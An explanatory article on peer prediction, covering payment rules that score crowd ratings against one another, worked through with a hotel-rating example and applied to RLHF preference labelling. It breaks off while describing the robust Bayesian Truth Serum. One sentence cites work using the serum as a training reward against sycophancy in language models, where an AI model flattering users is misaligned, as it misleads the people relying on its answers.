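# Peer prediction: scoring crowd votes against one another to elicit honest reports

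## Crowd votes as reports from agents

Peer prediction is a family of methods for paying or scoring people's judgments when nobody has the right answers. Each person earns points based on how their report compares with other people's reports about the same thing. The methods come from economics and computer science, where the general problem is called "information elicitation without verification". Researchers have proposed them for product ratings, academic peer review, the labelling of training data and the comparisons of chatbot answers that companies use to train language models.

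In all of these settings, a platform or laboratory wants honest, careful judgments but has no way to check them. *Machine-Learning Aided Peer Prediction*, by Liu and Chen, gives two examples. Whether a restaurant suits a Valentine's Day dinner is a matter of taste, so there is no true answer to check against. Which of many websites carry adult content does have a true answer, but looking at every site would cost too much. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004), which gave peer prediction its name, adds some less obvious cases. Only a product's owners know how often it breaks down. An admissions committee member who can veto a candidate can make her own negative rating come true, so the outcome doesn't independently test it. Some other outcomes arrive too late to motivate anybody now.

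According to Miller and colleagues, people then supply too few opinions, because forming one takes time and the benefit goes to someone else. They add that the opinions people do supply may be dishonest, because raters like to be nice, fear retaliation or have a stake in the result. Paying people to take part does not solve both problems. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) points out that a reward for answering can attract people who answer many questions without trying to be accurate.

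### Two views of a vote

Analysts usually treat unreliable votes as noisy measurements and try to average out the noise or correct for it. The crudest method is majority vote, which picks the most frequent label and, as *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) notes, assumes that all annotators are equally reliable. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979), written with errors in patient records in mind, instead gives each observer a separate table of error rates, such as how often she records "bad" when the truth is "good", and shows how to estimate these tables even when the true answers are unknown. The procedure guesses the true answers from the votes, estimates each observer's error rates against those guesses, uses the error rates to improve the guesses, and repeats until the estimates stop changing.

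In a simulation of people sorting retail products into price categories, *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) found that correcting votes with the Dawid–Skene method was six to seven percentage points more accurate than majority vote. The gain was about half that size when none of the simulated annotators was adversarial. But the experimenters fixed each annotator's accuracy in advance, so the simulation did not model people who stop reading the product names because they are paid the same either way.

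The agent view treats a vote as a person's choice, with both her effort and her honesty depending on what the vote earns her. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, describes this as what economists call a principal-agent problem, in which one party relies on another whose work he cannot fully observe. If careful work takes any effort and the respondent's pay does not depend on what she reports, it is irrational for her to work carefully. People are often more cooperative than this implies. Miller and colleagues cite a large sample from 1999 in which eBay users left feedback on more than half of transactions, although doing so was against their rational self-interest. Still, a lot of voting happens where voters have little goodwill and earn more per hour by working faster.

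The two views are compatible, and a platform may need both. The agent view adds a limit on what statistics can repair. If every guest of a hotel taps "good" without thinking, the votes agree perfectly, and reweighting them cannot recover what the guests did not bother to notice.

### The terms, with a hotel

Suppose a booking site asks each guest to rate a hotel "good" or "bad". The hotel is either well run or badly run, but the site does not know which.

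An *agent* is anyone who submits a report and may choose it strategically, such as Ana, who has just checked out of a hotel. Her *signal* is what she privately observes, in this case whether her stay was good or bad. Her *report* is the rating she submits, which may differ from her signal. For example, she might rate a bad stay "good" because the receptionist was kind. Ben, another guest of the same hotel, is her *peer* if the site uses his report to score hers. The *payment* is whatever Ana receives as a result, whether money, a discount or points towards a badge. The site can base the payment only on the reports, because it has no other information.

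An agent's signal can be wrong about the hotel, because even a well-run hotel has bad nights. A report is therefore honest if it matches the agent's signal, even if it doesn't match the truth.

The *common prior* is the set of beliefs that all agents share before anyone observes a signal. For example, everyone might believe that half of hotels are well run, and that a guest has a good stay 85% of the time at a well-run hotel and 45% of the time at a badly run one (the numbers come from an example in Miller and colleagues). Before her trip, Ana would then put the chance of a good stay at 0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 65%.

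Ana's stay changes what she expects of other guests. If it was good, the chance that the hotel is well run rises from 50% to about 65%, and the chance that Ben's stay is good rises to 71%. If it was bad, the chance that the hotel is well run drops to about 21%, and Ben's chance of a good stay drops to 54%. Ana's signal therefore carries information about Ben's, a property Miller and colleagues call stochastic relevance. Every method of peer prediction needs some version of it, because if Ana learned nothing about Ben's stay from her own, comparing their reports would reveal nothing about whether she was honest.

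A *strategy* is a rule that determines what an agent reports for each signal, such as "report what I saw" or "always say good". The agents are in a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium* when each one's strategy gives her the highest expected payment, given her signal, the common prior and everyone else's strategies, so none expects to gain by changing hers alone. Suppose that under the site's payment rule, Ana does best by reporting honestly when Ben and the others do, and the same holds for each of them. Then honest reporting by everyone is an equilibrium, called a *truthful equilibrium*.

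Honest reporting can be an equilibrium even when guests gain nothing by being honest. If the site pays every guest one euro per rating, whatever the rating, no report earns more than any other, so every pattern of behaviour is an equilibrium, including honesty. Miller and colleagues therefore ask for a *strict* equilibrium, in which an agent who departs from honesty expects to earn less. Even then, the same payment rule can also support an equilibrium in which everyone says "good" regardless of their experience, and the definition gives guests no way to choose between the two.

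### Proper scoring rules

The main tool for building such payments predates peer prediction and was made for an easier problem, in which the truth is eventually known. Suppose an inspector will visit the hotel next month and publish a pass or a fail. The site asks Ana for the probability that the hotel passes, and wants to pay her in a way that leads her to state the probability she believes.

A *proper scoring rule* is a payment for a probability forecast that is highest in expectation when the forecaster states her true belief. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to a 1950 paper by Brier, who wanted a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not play. The one that matters most in what follows is the logarithmic rule,

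S(p, y) = log p(y),

where p is the forecast, y is the outcome that occurs and p(y) is the probability that the forecast gave to it. (Waghmare and Ziegel use the opposite sign and treat the score as a penalty. Nothing of substance changes.) If Ana's true belief is q and she announces p, what she expects to gain over honesty is

Σ q(y) log p(y) − Σ q(y) log q(y) = Σ q(y) log [p(y)/q(y)] ≤ log Σ p(y) = log 1 = 0.

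The inequality holds because the logarithm curves downward, so the average of the logs is never above the log of the average. The two sides are equal only when p = q, so any forecast other than her true belief lowers her expected score.

If Ana believes that the hotel has a 70% chance of passing and reports 70%, her expected score (in natural logarithms) is 0.7 × log 0.7 + 0.3 × log 0.3, or about −0.61. If she exaggerates to 90%, it falls to −0.76, because a fail would lower her score much more. If she hedges at 50%, it is −0.69. Using these negative scores directly as payments would mean charging participants, but the site can multiply all the scores by a positive constant and add another constant without changing the incentive to report honestly. Miller and colleagues scale the payments this way so that they are large enough to compensate people for the effort of forming a judgment.

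The argument assumes that Ana cares only about her average payment. A risk-averse agent prefers a smaller but safer sum, and she may move her forecast towards the middle to get one. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) designs the payments so that the agent's utility from the money, rather than the money itself, follows a proper rule. This requires the designer to know how risk-averse she is.

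Lehmann is firm that the site should use an inspector where one exists, because when reports can be compared with the truth, a risk-neutral agent does best to state her true belief whatever anybody else does. The inspection doesn't have to be certain, since a small chance of it scales down the expected payment without changing which forecast maximizes it. Peer prediction is for cases where that chance is zero or the inspector would come too late. It scores Ana's report against Ben's instead of the inspector's verdict, and the drawback is that Ana's best report now depends on what Ben does.

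### Comparisons that train a reward model

Companies that train language models face the same shortage of answer keys. They can check the answer to a sum, but they have no such test for most of what people ask a chatbot, so they use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides it into three steps. The developer trains a language model to follow instructions, collects human preferences and trains a reward model on them, and then adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly with the reward model.

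In the middle step, an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and indicates which response she prefers. The standard way to turn many such choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response a score r and sets

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The sigmoid function σ converts any number into a probability. If the two scores are equal, the annotator has a 50% chance of picking a. The chance rises to 73% if a leads by one point and 95% if it leads by three. Because the prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, adding the same amount to both leaves it unchanged. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore concludes that developers should not read a reward model's raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

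Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the collected comparisons. This is again the logarithmic scoring rule with its sign reversed, where the reward model is the forecaster and the annotator's choice is the outcome. Training therefore uses a proper scoring rule to score the forecast of the vote, but it doesn't score the vote itself, so a reward model that accurately predicts careless choices still gets an excellent score.

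The agents at this step are the annotators. According to Lambert, professional workforces now produce the preference data for the most popular models, and developers commonly buy it from specialist vendors. A small contract of around $500,000 might deliver weekly batches for six weeks, and the buyer can expect to discard a larger share of the early batches for poor quality. The agent can also be another language model. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes methods in which a model labels the pairs, either by following written principles or by using its own judgment. Lambert finds that academic work gets comparable results from synthetic preferences, but leading laboratories still treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

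An annotator's signal is the judgment she reaches after reading both responses, not an observation of a correct answer, and her report is the click. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference data as judgments that people make under instructions, cultural context and time pressure, and notes that reasonable annotators may disagree. It also warns that a labeller may reward confidence in a wrong answer. She can do so while reporting her judgment honestly. She can also click on the longer response without reading either one, and the dataset will record both clicks in the same way.

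In Rawat's summary, "Feedback is elicited through a mechanism, not passively observed", and the labellers who give it may be inattentive, strategic or ideologically motivated. *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) groups these annotators with conference reviewers and with students who rank each other's assignments. In all three settings, the evaluators have informative but imperfect signals, more effort improves their judgments, and there is often no ground truth. Under the standard procedure, annotators' pay does not depend on whether they read carefully, but researchers have begun to design payment rules for these comparisons.

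### Eliciting, combining and grading

A booking site that collects ratings has several jobs, and a payment rule won't necessarily do all of them. The site has to get honest reports from its guests (elicitation) and combine them into one score for the hotel (aggregation). It may also want to know which guests are good judges, so that it can give them a badge or more weight next time (grading the reporters).

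A method that does one of these jobs well may do another badly. Majority vote aggregates reports but gives nobody a reason to be honest. Dawid and Skene's method aggregates reports and also grades the observers by estimating their error rates, but it takes their behaviour as given. Peer prediction is mainly a tool for elicitation. A site could use it to get an honest report from every guest and still combine the reports badly, for instance by letting five honest novices outvote one honest expert. Lehmann accordingly treats combining forecasts as a related but separate problem.

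Elicitation and grading are the hardest pair to distinguish, because both give each reporter a number. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2021), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, study them in a classroom where students mark one another's work. The marks determine each assignment's grade, and each student also needs a grade for how well she marked. A mechanism in which honest marking earns the highest score on average is not enough to set that second grade. As they put it, an A with 80% probability and an F with 20% is not the same as a B. They want the score to measure the quality of a student's marking, a property they call measurement integrity. They tested existing mechanisms on simulated students and on real peer-grading data, and most did poorly against simple baselines. The mechanisms that measured quality best were also highly vulnerable to strategic reporting, although adding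 a statistical model of the graders improved some mechanisms in both respects.

The gap arises because a rule can make honesty Ana's best choice on average over all the stays Ben might have had, but Ben has only one stay. Even at a well-run hotel, 15% of stays go badly. If Ben's does, Ana's careful, honest "good" may earn her less than a careless guest gets for tapping "bad".

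## Scoring one vote against another

Suppose the booking site now lists a hotel with a good reputation. Ana, Ben, the other guests and the site all believe that the hotel is high quality with probability 0.8. A guest has a good stay with probability 0.9 if the quality is high and 0.4 if it is low, and apart from the hotel's quality nothing links one guest's stay to another's. The chance that any given guest has a good stay is then

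0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80.

If Ana's stay is good, the chance of high quality rises to 0.72/0.80 = 0.90 by Bayes' rule, and she expects Ben's stay to be good with probability 0.90 × 0.9 + 0.10 × 0.4 = 0.85. If her stay is bad, the chance of high quality drops to 0.08/0.20 = 0.40, and she expects Ben's stay to be good with probability 0.40 × 0.9 + 0.60 × 0.4 = 0.60. A bad stay halves the probability she gives to high quality, but she still thinks Ben's stay was probably good.

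### Paying guests to agree

The simplest way to use Ben's vote is to pay Ana one euro if hers matches it, a scheme known as output agreement. This works after a good stay, because an honest "good" matches Ben's honest vote 85% of the time. After a bad stay, though, she earns 40 cents on average by honestly voting "bad" and 60 by voting "good", so she votes "good" whatever happened. Ben can reason the same way, and once he does, Ana's "good" is certain to match. The site then collects only "good" votes, which contain no information about the hotel.

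Miller and colleagues describe the same problem on eBay, where a buyer who has a bad experience with a highly rated seller still expects the next buyer to be satisfied.

Matching does work under a condition that *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) calls self-dominating signals. Whatever an agent observes, that same observation must be the likeliest one for her peer:

Pr(peer sees s | I saw s) > Pr(peer sees s′ | I saw s) for every other signal s′.

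In the hotel example, "good" meets the condition (0.85 against 0.15) and "bad" fails it (0.40 against 0.60). Output agreement therefore fails to elicit honest reports about this well-regarded hotel, where a bad report would be more surprising than a good one. With the same guest experiences, both answers would meet the condition if the prior chance of high quality were lower, between 10% and 60%. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) proves that matching stays truthful even when agents have different priors and update them differently, provided each agent's beliefs satisfy the condition.

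Output agreement has nevertheless worked well in practice. In the ESP game, which has produced labels for over 100 million images, two players see the same image, type words for it separately and score when they type the same word. To explain this success, Waggoner and Chen (2013) prove in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification* that output agreement can support a strict equilibrium in which players give the correct answer according to their common knowledge, meaning what all of them know, know that the others know, and so on. Two people looking at a picture of a dog both know it is a dog, so "dog" is a good answer. A player who recognises a rare breed gains nothing by naming it. Ana's bad stay is like the rare breed, because she and Ben have only the prior in common. The prior makes "good" the natural vote, and the site learns nothing from that vote because it already knew the prior.

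Players who start out honest may not even reach the answer that common knowledge supports. Waggoner and Chen give an example with three possible states of the world, with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. With colours in place of their symbols, a hidden card is red in the first state and blue in the other two. One player learns only whether the first state holds, and the other learns only whether the third does. Each earns a point if they name the same colour.

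Suppose the first player learns that the first state is not the true one. She is now certain that the card is blue, but she thinks there is a 58% chance of the second state, in which her partner cannot rule out the first state and honestly says "red". Her best answer is therefore "red". If she always says "red", he should too, and they settle on "red" even though blue was more likely from the start. Waggoner and Chen don't claim that people reason this way, and they show that the problem disappears when players report an average instead of a most likely value.

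Even the self-dominating condition may offer less protection than it seems to. In *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) point out that real impressions carry more detail than "good" or "bad". In their example, graders judge an essay on a continuous scale, and each grader's impression is the essay's quality plus private noise, both drawn from a standard normal distribution. The teacher asks them to report "high" above 0.1 and "low" below it. If graders saw only which side of the line their impression fell on, rewarding matching reports would encourage honesty, since an honest "high" would match another grader's honest report 64% of the time and an honest "low" 69% of the time.

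But a grader whose impression is 0.11 knows it is borderline and puts the chance that her peer is above the line at only 48%, so she reports "low". Once graders like her do this, the effective line moves up, perhaps to 0.13, and the next group of borderline graders faces the same choice. Eventually everyone reports "low". Only a line at exactly zero is an equilibrium, and any small error starts the line drifting away from it. The drift depends on people noticing small differences in their expected pay, which many won't. But a hotel guest who had a mediocre stay is in the same position as the borderline grader.

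### Scoring the forecast behind the vote

After a bad stay, Ana still thinks Ben's stay was probably good, but her estimate of the chance that it was bad rises from 20% to 40%. The mechanism that Miller and colleagues published in *Management Science* in 2005 pays her for that change in belief rather than for agreeing with Ben.

Ana submits only her vote. The site assumes that the vote is honest and works out what an honest voter would now believe about Ben. A vote of "good" becomes a forecast that Ben will vote "good" with probability 0.85, and a vote of "bad" becomes a forecast of 0.60. The site then waits for Ben's vote and scores the forecast with a proper scoring rule. The logarithmic rule gives Ana these scores:

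| | Ben votes "good" | Ben votes "bad" |
|---|---|---|
| Ana votes "good" | ln 0.85 = −0.163 | ln 0.15 = −1.897 |
| Ana votes "bad" | ln 0.60 = −0.511 | ln 0.40 = −0.916 |

Suppose Ana's stay was bad and Ben is honest. If she votes "bad", she expects

0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4 = −0.673.

If she votes "good", she expects

0.6 ln 0.85 + 0.4 ln 0.15 = −0.856.

After a good stay, an honest vote scores −0.423 on average and a false one −0.572, so honesty is better. Honesty is a strict equilibrium because Ana's vote selects one of two forecasts, and under a proper scoring rule she does best with the one she believes, which is the one her honest vote selects. She doesn't have to calculate any of this herself, as long as she trusts the site to do it correctly and expects Ben to be honest.

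If Ana votes "bad", she scores better when Ben votes "good" than when he agrees with her, because her vote counts as a forecast that he will probably vote "good". Her incentive to be honest depends on the comparison within each column of the table. Voting "bad" instead of "good" lowers her score by 0.348 if Ben votes "good" and raises it by 0.981 if he votes "bad". She should therefore vote "good" only if she thinks the probability that Ben will do so is above 0.981/(0.348 + 0.981), or about 74%. Under output agreement the threshold was 50%, below both of her possible beliefs, 85% and 60%, but the scoring rule moves it between them.

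A site can get the same effect by paying only when two reports match, and paying more for a match on the rarer report. *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2009) gives the example of a plumber whose customers are usually satisfied. A customer earns $1.54 for matching another's positive report and $2.62 for matching a negative one. An honest report then earns a dollar more on average than a lie, whether the customer's experience was good or bad. In the hotel example, paying €3 for a match on "bad" and €1 for a match on "good" would also work. After a bad stay, Ana earns an average of 3 × 0.40 = €1.20 by reporting "bad" and €0.60 by reporting "good". After a good stay, she earns €0.85 by reporting "good" and €0.45 by reporting "bad". Honesty is an equilibrium whenever the payment for matching on "bad" is between 1.5 and about 5.7 times the payment for matching on "good".

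### If the site has the wrong prior

To set those prizes or fill in the table, the site needs to know what guests believe, and an error can lead honest guests to lie. Suppose Ana has read that the hotel recently changed hands, and she gives it only a 40% chance of being high quality before she arrives. After a good stay, she expects Ben's stay to be good with probability 70%, which is below the 74% line, so her best vote is "bad". A guest who started out 95% sure that the hotel was high quality would still expect Ben to have a good stay with probability 78% after a bad stay of her own, so she would vote "good".

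Miller and colleagues suggest estimating the prior from old ratings. A site could group its past hotels by the share of "good" votes they received and use the proportion of hotels in each group as its prior for the next hotel. This works best if the old votes were honest, which is a problem for a site that introduces payments because it distrusts its ratings. If guests know something the site doesn't, Miller and colleagues propose letting them report their other beliefs separately, ideally before the stay, so that the site can calculate the forecast each guest would have made herself.

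Waggoner and Chen prove that if payments depend only on the reports, no mechanism can make honesty strictly best in every case unless the designer knows or restricts what the participants believe. Their proof puts one expert among people who cannot tell her signals apart. The others act the same way whatever she sees, so a report that is best for her after one signal is equally good after another. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024) say in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* that needing to know the prior has been seen as a major obstacle to using peer prediction in practice. Later mechanisms do without the prior by asking voters to predict the vote or by comparing their reports on many similar items.

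### Everyone votes "good"

The second weakness remains even if the site knows the prior exactly. Suppose Ben and all the other guests vote "good" regardless of their stays. If Ana votes "good" too, she scores ln 0.85 = −0.163 for certain. If she votes "bad", she scores −0.511. She votes "good", so does everyone else, and nobody gains by changing alone. This is an uninformative equilibrium, and it pays better than the truthful one. An honest guest among honest guests averages

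0.8 × (−0.423) + 0.2 × (−0.673) = −0.473.

Unanimous "bad" is an equilibrium as well, although at −0.916 each it isn't a tempting one.

Jurca and Faltings proved in 2005 that no choice of payments avoids this when the site has two possible votes and scores each against a single peer. To make honesty an equilibrium, the site has to pay more for "good" than for "bad" when the peer votes "good", and more for "bad" than for "good" when the peer votes "bad". But those payments also mean that no guest gains by departing from a unanimous vote. At least one of the unanimous votes then pays more than honesty, because honest guests sometimes disagree.

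Uninformative equilibria still exist with more peers or more possible votes, though they need not pay better. Waggoner and Chen show that every mechanism with a finite set of possible reports has at least one. If all participants ignore their signals, they are playing an ordinary game with a fixed table of payments, and Nash's theorem guarantees that such a game has an equilibrium, which may require players to choose at random.

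*Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) raises the concern that payments could make things worse by leading people who would otherwise have been honest to look for the best-paid vote. It cites laboratory evidence that this matters, and one study in which it did not appear to.

Part of the crowd can also gain by colluding. *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (Han, Tao and colleagues, 2025) studies how large a colluding group must be before it gains by abandoning honesty, in a version of the mechanism that averages each agent's score over all her peers. If 12 of the hotel's 100 guests agree in advance always to vote "good" and the other 88 are honest, the 12 expect to earn slightly more than they would by being honest. If guests join only when they would still expect to gain after a bad stay, the group needs 28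 members. Miller and colleagues had mentioned collusion as a possible limitation. They suggested choosing each guest's peer at random after the votes are in, and sending an outside expert to check suspicious patterns.

### Using three peers

Jurca and Faltings fix this by comparing Ana with three other guests and no longer rewarding unanimity. She earns a substantial payment only if exactly two of the three agree with her. If she is to earn about one euro more by being honest than by lying after either kind of stay, their formula gives the following payments in the hotel example.

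| "Good" votes among the three peers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana votes "bad" | 0 | €10.65 | 0 | 1 cent |
| Ana votes "good" | 1 cent | 0 | €6.94 | 0 |

After a bad stay, Ana thinks there is a 27% chance that exactly one of her three peers had a good stay, and the same chance that exactly two did. Voting "bad" therefore earns her about €2.88 on average, and voting "good" about €1.88. After a good stay, the chances of exactly one and exactly two are 7% and 25%, so "good" earns her about €1.72 and "bad" about €0.72. But if all three peers always vote "good", her own "good" earns nothing and "bad" earns one cent, which gives her a reason to break the unanimous vote.

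The scheme needs at least three peers because it has to reward a "bad" vote at one count of "good" votes among the peers and a "good" vote at a higher count, and neither count can be unanimous. With two peers, the only count that isn't unanimous is one "good" vote.

This protection raises the average payment to an honest guest in the hotel example to €1.95. The cheapest scheme with three peers and the same one-euro incentive, which pays only for unanimous agreement, costs €1.35. Jurca and Faltings also offer a compromise that allows payments for unanimity but keeps them just below what honesty earns on average. Unanimous voting may still be an equilibrium, but it is no longer more profitable than honesty. In their plumber example, the compromise reduces the average payment per honest report from about $1.82 to $1.30.

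The repair is designed for guests who all follow the same fixed rule, such as "always vote good", and it fails against slightly more elaborate arrangements. An earlier paper by Jurca and Faltings, *Collusion-resistant, Incentive-compatible Feedback Payments*, proved that if agents can agree in advance to play different parts, no payment scheme can eliminate every lying equilibrium. With the payments above, three guests could always vote "good" while the fourth always votes "bad". Each of the three would earn €6.94 and the fourth one cent, and none of the four would gain by switching alone. The fourth guest has good reason to refuse this arrangement, unless the others pay him or one person controls all four accounts.

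Guests can also vote at random. Jurca and Faltings set this possibility aside because they thought such strategies too complicated to appear in practice. Suppose each guest ignores her stay and votes "good" with probability 0.61. Either vote then earns about €3.01 on average, so nobody gains by changing. That is more than the €1.95 for honesty, because random voters produce the rewarded two-to-one splits more often than honest ones do. Real guests seem unlikely to find this equilibrium by themselves, but a website could tell them about it.

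Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, take these random strategies into account. They keep two possible signals and a known prior, and compare each agent with all the others. They then choose and adjust the scoring rule so that honesty generally pays more than every other equilibrium. Their method requires one signal to be more common, as "good" is here. If the two were equally common, the site might not be able to tell honest voting from relabelling, in which everyone swaps "good" and "bad".

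Limiting how many guests collude helps more than limiting how cleverly they do it. If enough guests always report honestly, the site can design payments that make honesty each colluder's best choice, whatever the other colluders do. Jurca and Faltings show that this is impossible once colluders are in the majority. In their 5,000 randomly generated problems, the cost began to rise exponentially when colluders made up more than about a third of the group.

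### Paying for effort

So far Ana has already known whether her stay was good. Suppose instead that she needs time to judge it properly, and that she values this time at 50 cents. If she skips the effort and votes "good", she scores 0.8 ln 0.85 + 0.2 ln 0.15 = −0.509 on average against honest peers. If she makes the effort and votes honestly, she averages −0.473. The effort raises her average score by only 0.037 points, because four times out of five it leads her to the same vote.

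The site can make those points worth more by multiplying every score by a positive number α. Miller and colleagues show that agents will make the effort if

α > c / (Z(1) − Z(0)),

where c is the cost of the effort, Z(1) is the expected score with it and Z(0) is the best expected score without it. For Ana this is 0.50/0.037, or about 13.6, so the site could pay 14 euros per point. The same multiplier can outweigh a bribe. If the manager offers Ana five euros for a "good" rating after a bad stay, the site needs more than 27 euros per point, since honesty is then worth only 0.183 points more than lying.

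The scores are all negative, so the site also has to add a constant. At 14 euros per point, it must add €26.56 to ensure that Ana never owes money. She then receives between nothing and €24.28 for a vote. If she is honest, she receives about €19.94 on average for 50 cents' worth of thought, and a guest who votes "good" without thinking receives only about 51 cents less.

The site could reduce the average payment to 50 cents by using a smaller constant. But an honest guest who votes "good" and whose peer votes "bad" would then owe more than 19 euros, which happens to about one honest guest in eight. Scoring each guest against many peers and averaging the results would make these bills smaller, but it couldn't remove the risk that the hotel itself turns out to be bad.

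Much of this expense comes from the logarithmic rule. If the site instead pays €2.50 for a match on "good" and €10 for a match on "bad", an honest guest earns €2.50 on average. Always voting "good" or always voting "bad" earns an average of €2.00 against honest peers, so honest voting earns 50 cents more, exactly what the effort costs. No scheme that uses a single peer and never charges anyone can make honest voting worth the effort for less. But the cheaper scheme is more exposed to collusion, because guests who all vote "bad" would collect €10 each.

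Miller and colleagues also show how to run the mechanism at no net cost to the site. With at least three guests, the site can pay Ana her own score minus the score of another guest, chosen so that her vote can't affect that guest's score. Her incentives stay the same, and the payments to all the guests add up to zero. An honest guest then earns nothing on average, so if her effort costs 50 cents, she is better off not rating unless she enjoys it or the site requires it. Since the total is fixed, the guests can no longer all earn more by voting "good" together, but each would still save 50 cents by skipping the effort.

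## Asking voters to predict the vote

The site can set Ana's payments correctly only if it knows what guests believe about one another's stays, so it can ask them. Dražen Prelec of MIT published a way to do this, the Bayesian Truth Serum, in *Science* in 2004. Each guest submits her own vote and a forecast of how the other guests will vote. The site scores the votes against the forecasts, so it needs no beliefs of its own about the hotel.

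### The two parts of the score

Let x(k) be the share of guests who vote for answer k. Let y(k) be the geometric mean of their forecasts of that share, which the site finds by averaging the logarithms of the forecasts and then undoing the logarithm. If Ana votes k and forecasts a share p(j) for each answer j, she scores

log [x(k)/y(k)] + α Σ x(j) log [p(j)/x(j)].

The first term, the information score, is positive when Ana's answer is more common than the crowd predicted. The second, the prediction score, is zero if her forecast matches the actual shares and negative otherwise. The site chooses the positive weight α.

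The prediction score again uses the logarithmic scoring rule, but applies it to the whole crowd's votes instead of a single outcome. In a large crowd, Ana's own vote barely changes the vote shares, so she does best to forecast the shares she expects. With the probabilities from the previous section, she forecasts 40% "bad" votes after a bad stay and 15% after a good one.

Suppose the hotel's quality is low and everyone is honest. Then 60% of guests have bad stays and vote "bad". They forecast a 40% share for "bad", while the other guests forecast 15%, so the geometric mean of the forecasts is 0.40^0.6 × 0.15^0.4, or about 27%. A "bad" vote scores log (0.60/0.27) = +0.80. If the quality is high, "bad" gets only 10% of the votes against a mean forecast of 17%, and scores −0.50. Ana doesn't know the quality, but she believes there is a 60% chance that it is low after a bad stay and a 10% chance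 after a good one. The last two columns show her expected information scores.

| Ana's vote | Quality is low | Quality is high | Expected after a bad stay | Expected after a good stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bad" | +0.80 | −0.50 | +0.28 | −0.37 |
| "good" | −0.54 | +0.09 | −0.29 | +0.03 |

Honesty pays after either kind of stay, even though Ana still thinks after a bad stay that most guests will vote "good".

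A guest's own stay changes her forecast of the vote. After a bad stay, she expects 40% of guests to vote "bad", but she knows that guests with good stays, probably the majority, will forecast only 15%. So she thinks the crowd is underestimating "bad". A guest with a good stay thinks the crowd is underestimating "good", because some guests had bad stays and forecast too few "good" votes.

Bayes' rule makes this exact. Write q for the hotel's true quality. The share of honest guests who vote k is P(k|q), and a guest whose own stay was j forecasts P(k|j). Since stays are independent once the quality is fixed,

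P(k|q) / P(k|j) = P(q|k, j) / P(q|j).

The information score is the logarithm of this ratio, averaged over all the other guests' stays j. Ana's vote affects only the numerator on the right-hand side, P(q|k, j), which is the probability a forecaster would give to the true quality after learning of one stay of type k and one of type j. By voting, Ana chooses the evidence for that forecast. The logarithmic rule rewards honest forecasts most, so she does best to report the stay she actually had. In a large honest crowd, she is scored as if an inspector had published the hotel's quality.

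With α = 1, all the guests' scores add up to zero whatever they report. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) relies on this property when it uses the serum as a training reward for a language model. In the hotel example, a guest with a bad stay expects a total of +0.14 and a guest with a good stay −0.03, so the site has to add a constant to the scores to avoid charging most of its customers. The zero sum also means that guests gain nothing on average by voting "good" together. If they all vote "good" and forecast 100% "good", each scores zero, the same as the average for honest guests. With α = ½, honest guests average about +0.04 and unanimous ones still score zero, whereas under the mechanism of Miller and colleagues unanimous guests scored higher than honest ones.

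### What the guests must have in common

The guests still need to share a prior, even though the site no longer needs to know it. Suppose again that Ana has read that the hotel changed hands and gives it only a 40% chance of high quality before her trip. If the other guests still start from 80% and she knows it, the scores in the table still apply to her, but she weighs them differently. After a good stay she puts the chance of high quality at 60%, so she expects −0.16 for "good" and +0.02 for "bad". She votes "bad", as she would have under the older mechanism.

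The serum also requires that different stays lead to different forecasts, because otherwise no answer would look underestimated to anyone. It also requires a large crowd, and how large depends on the prior, which the site doesn't know. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives an example with three agents. The good state has a probability of 0.7, and an agent sees a "high" signal with probability 0.8 in the good state and 0.1 in the bad one. An agent who sees "high" has an expected score of −0.45 for reporting it and +0.30 for lying. In an unlimited crowd, the expected scores would be +0.19 for the honest report and −0.24 for the lie.

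The problem arises because the shares are coarse. The small-group version of the formula leaves out the agent being scored and one other, so with three agents only one vote remains. A correction that avoids zeros turns that vote into a share of one third or two thirds. An agent who saw "high" expects that the remaining agent probably saw it too and forecast a 76% share for "high". Because two thirds is less than 76%, "high" looks overestimated.

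Extreme forecasts cause problems in crowds of any size. If a guest forecasts no "bad" votes and someone votes "bad", her score is negative infinity. Her forecast also makes the crowd's geometric mean forecast for "bad" zero, so everyone who votes "bad" gets an infinite score.

### Versions for small groups

Witkowski and Parkes fix both problems for questions with two answers. Their robust version uses the same two reports, works with three or more agents, and never requires anyone to pay.

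To score Ana, the site picks two other guests, Ben and Carla. It scores Ana's forecast of the share of "good" votes against Carla's vote with the quadratic rule, a proper scoring rule that gives 2y − y² if Carla votes "good" and 1 − y² if she votes "bad", where y is the forecast. To score Ana's vote, the site moves Ben's forecast up if Ana votes "good" or down if she votes "bad", by the forecast's distance from 0 or 100%, whichever is nearer. It then scores the adjusted forecast against Carla's vote with the same rule.

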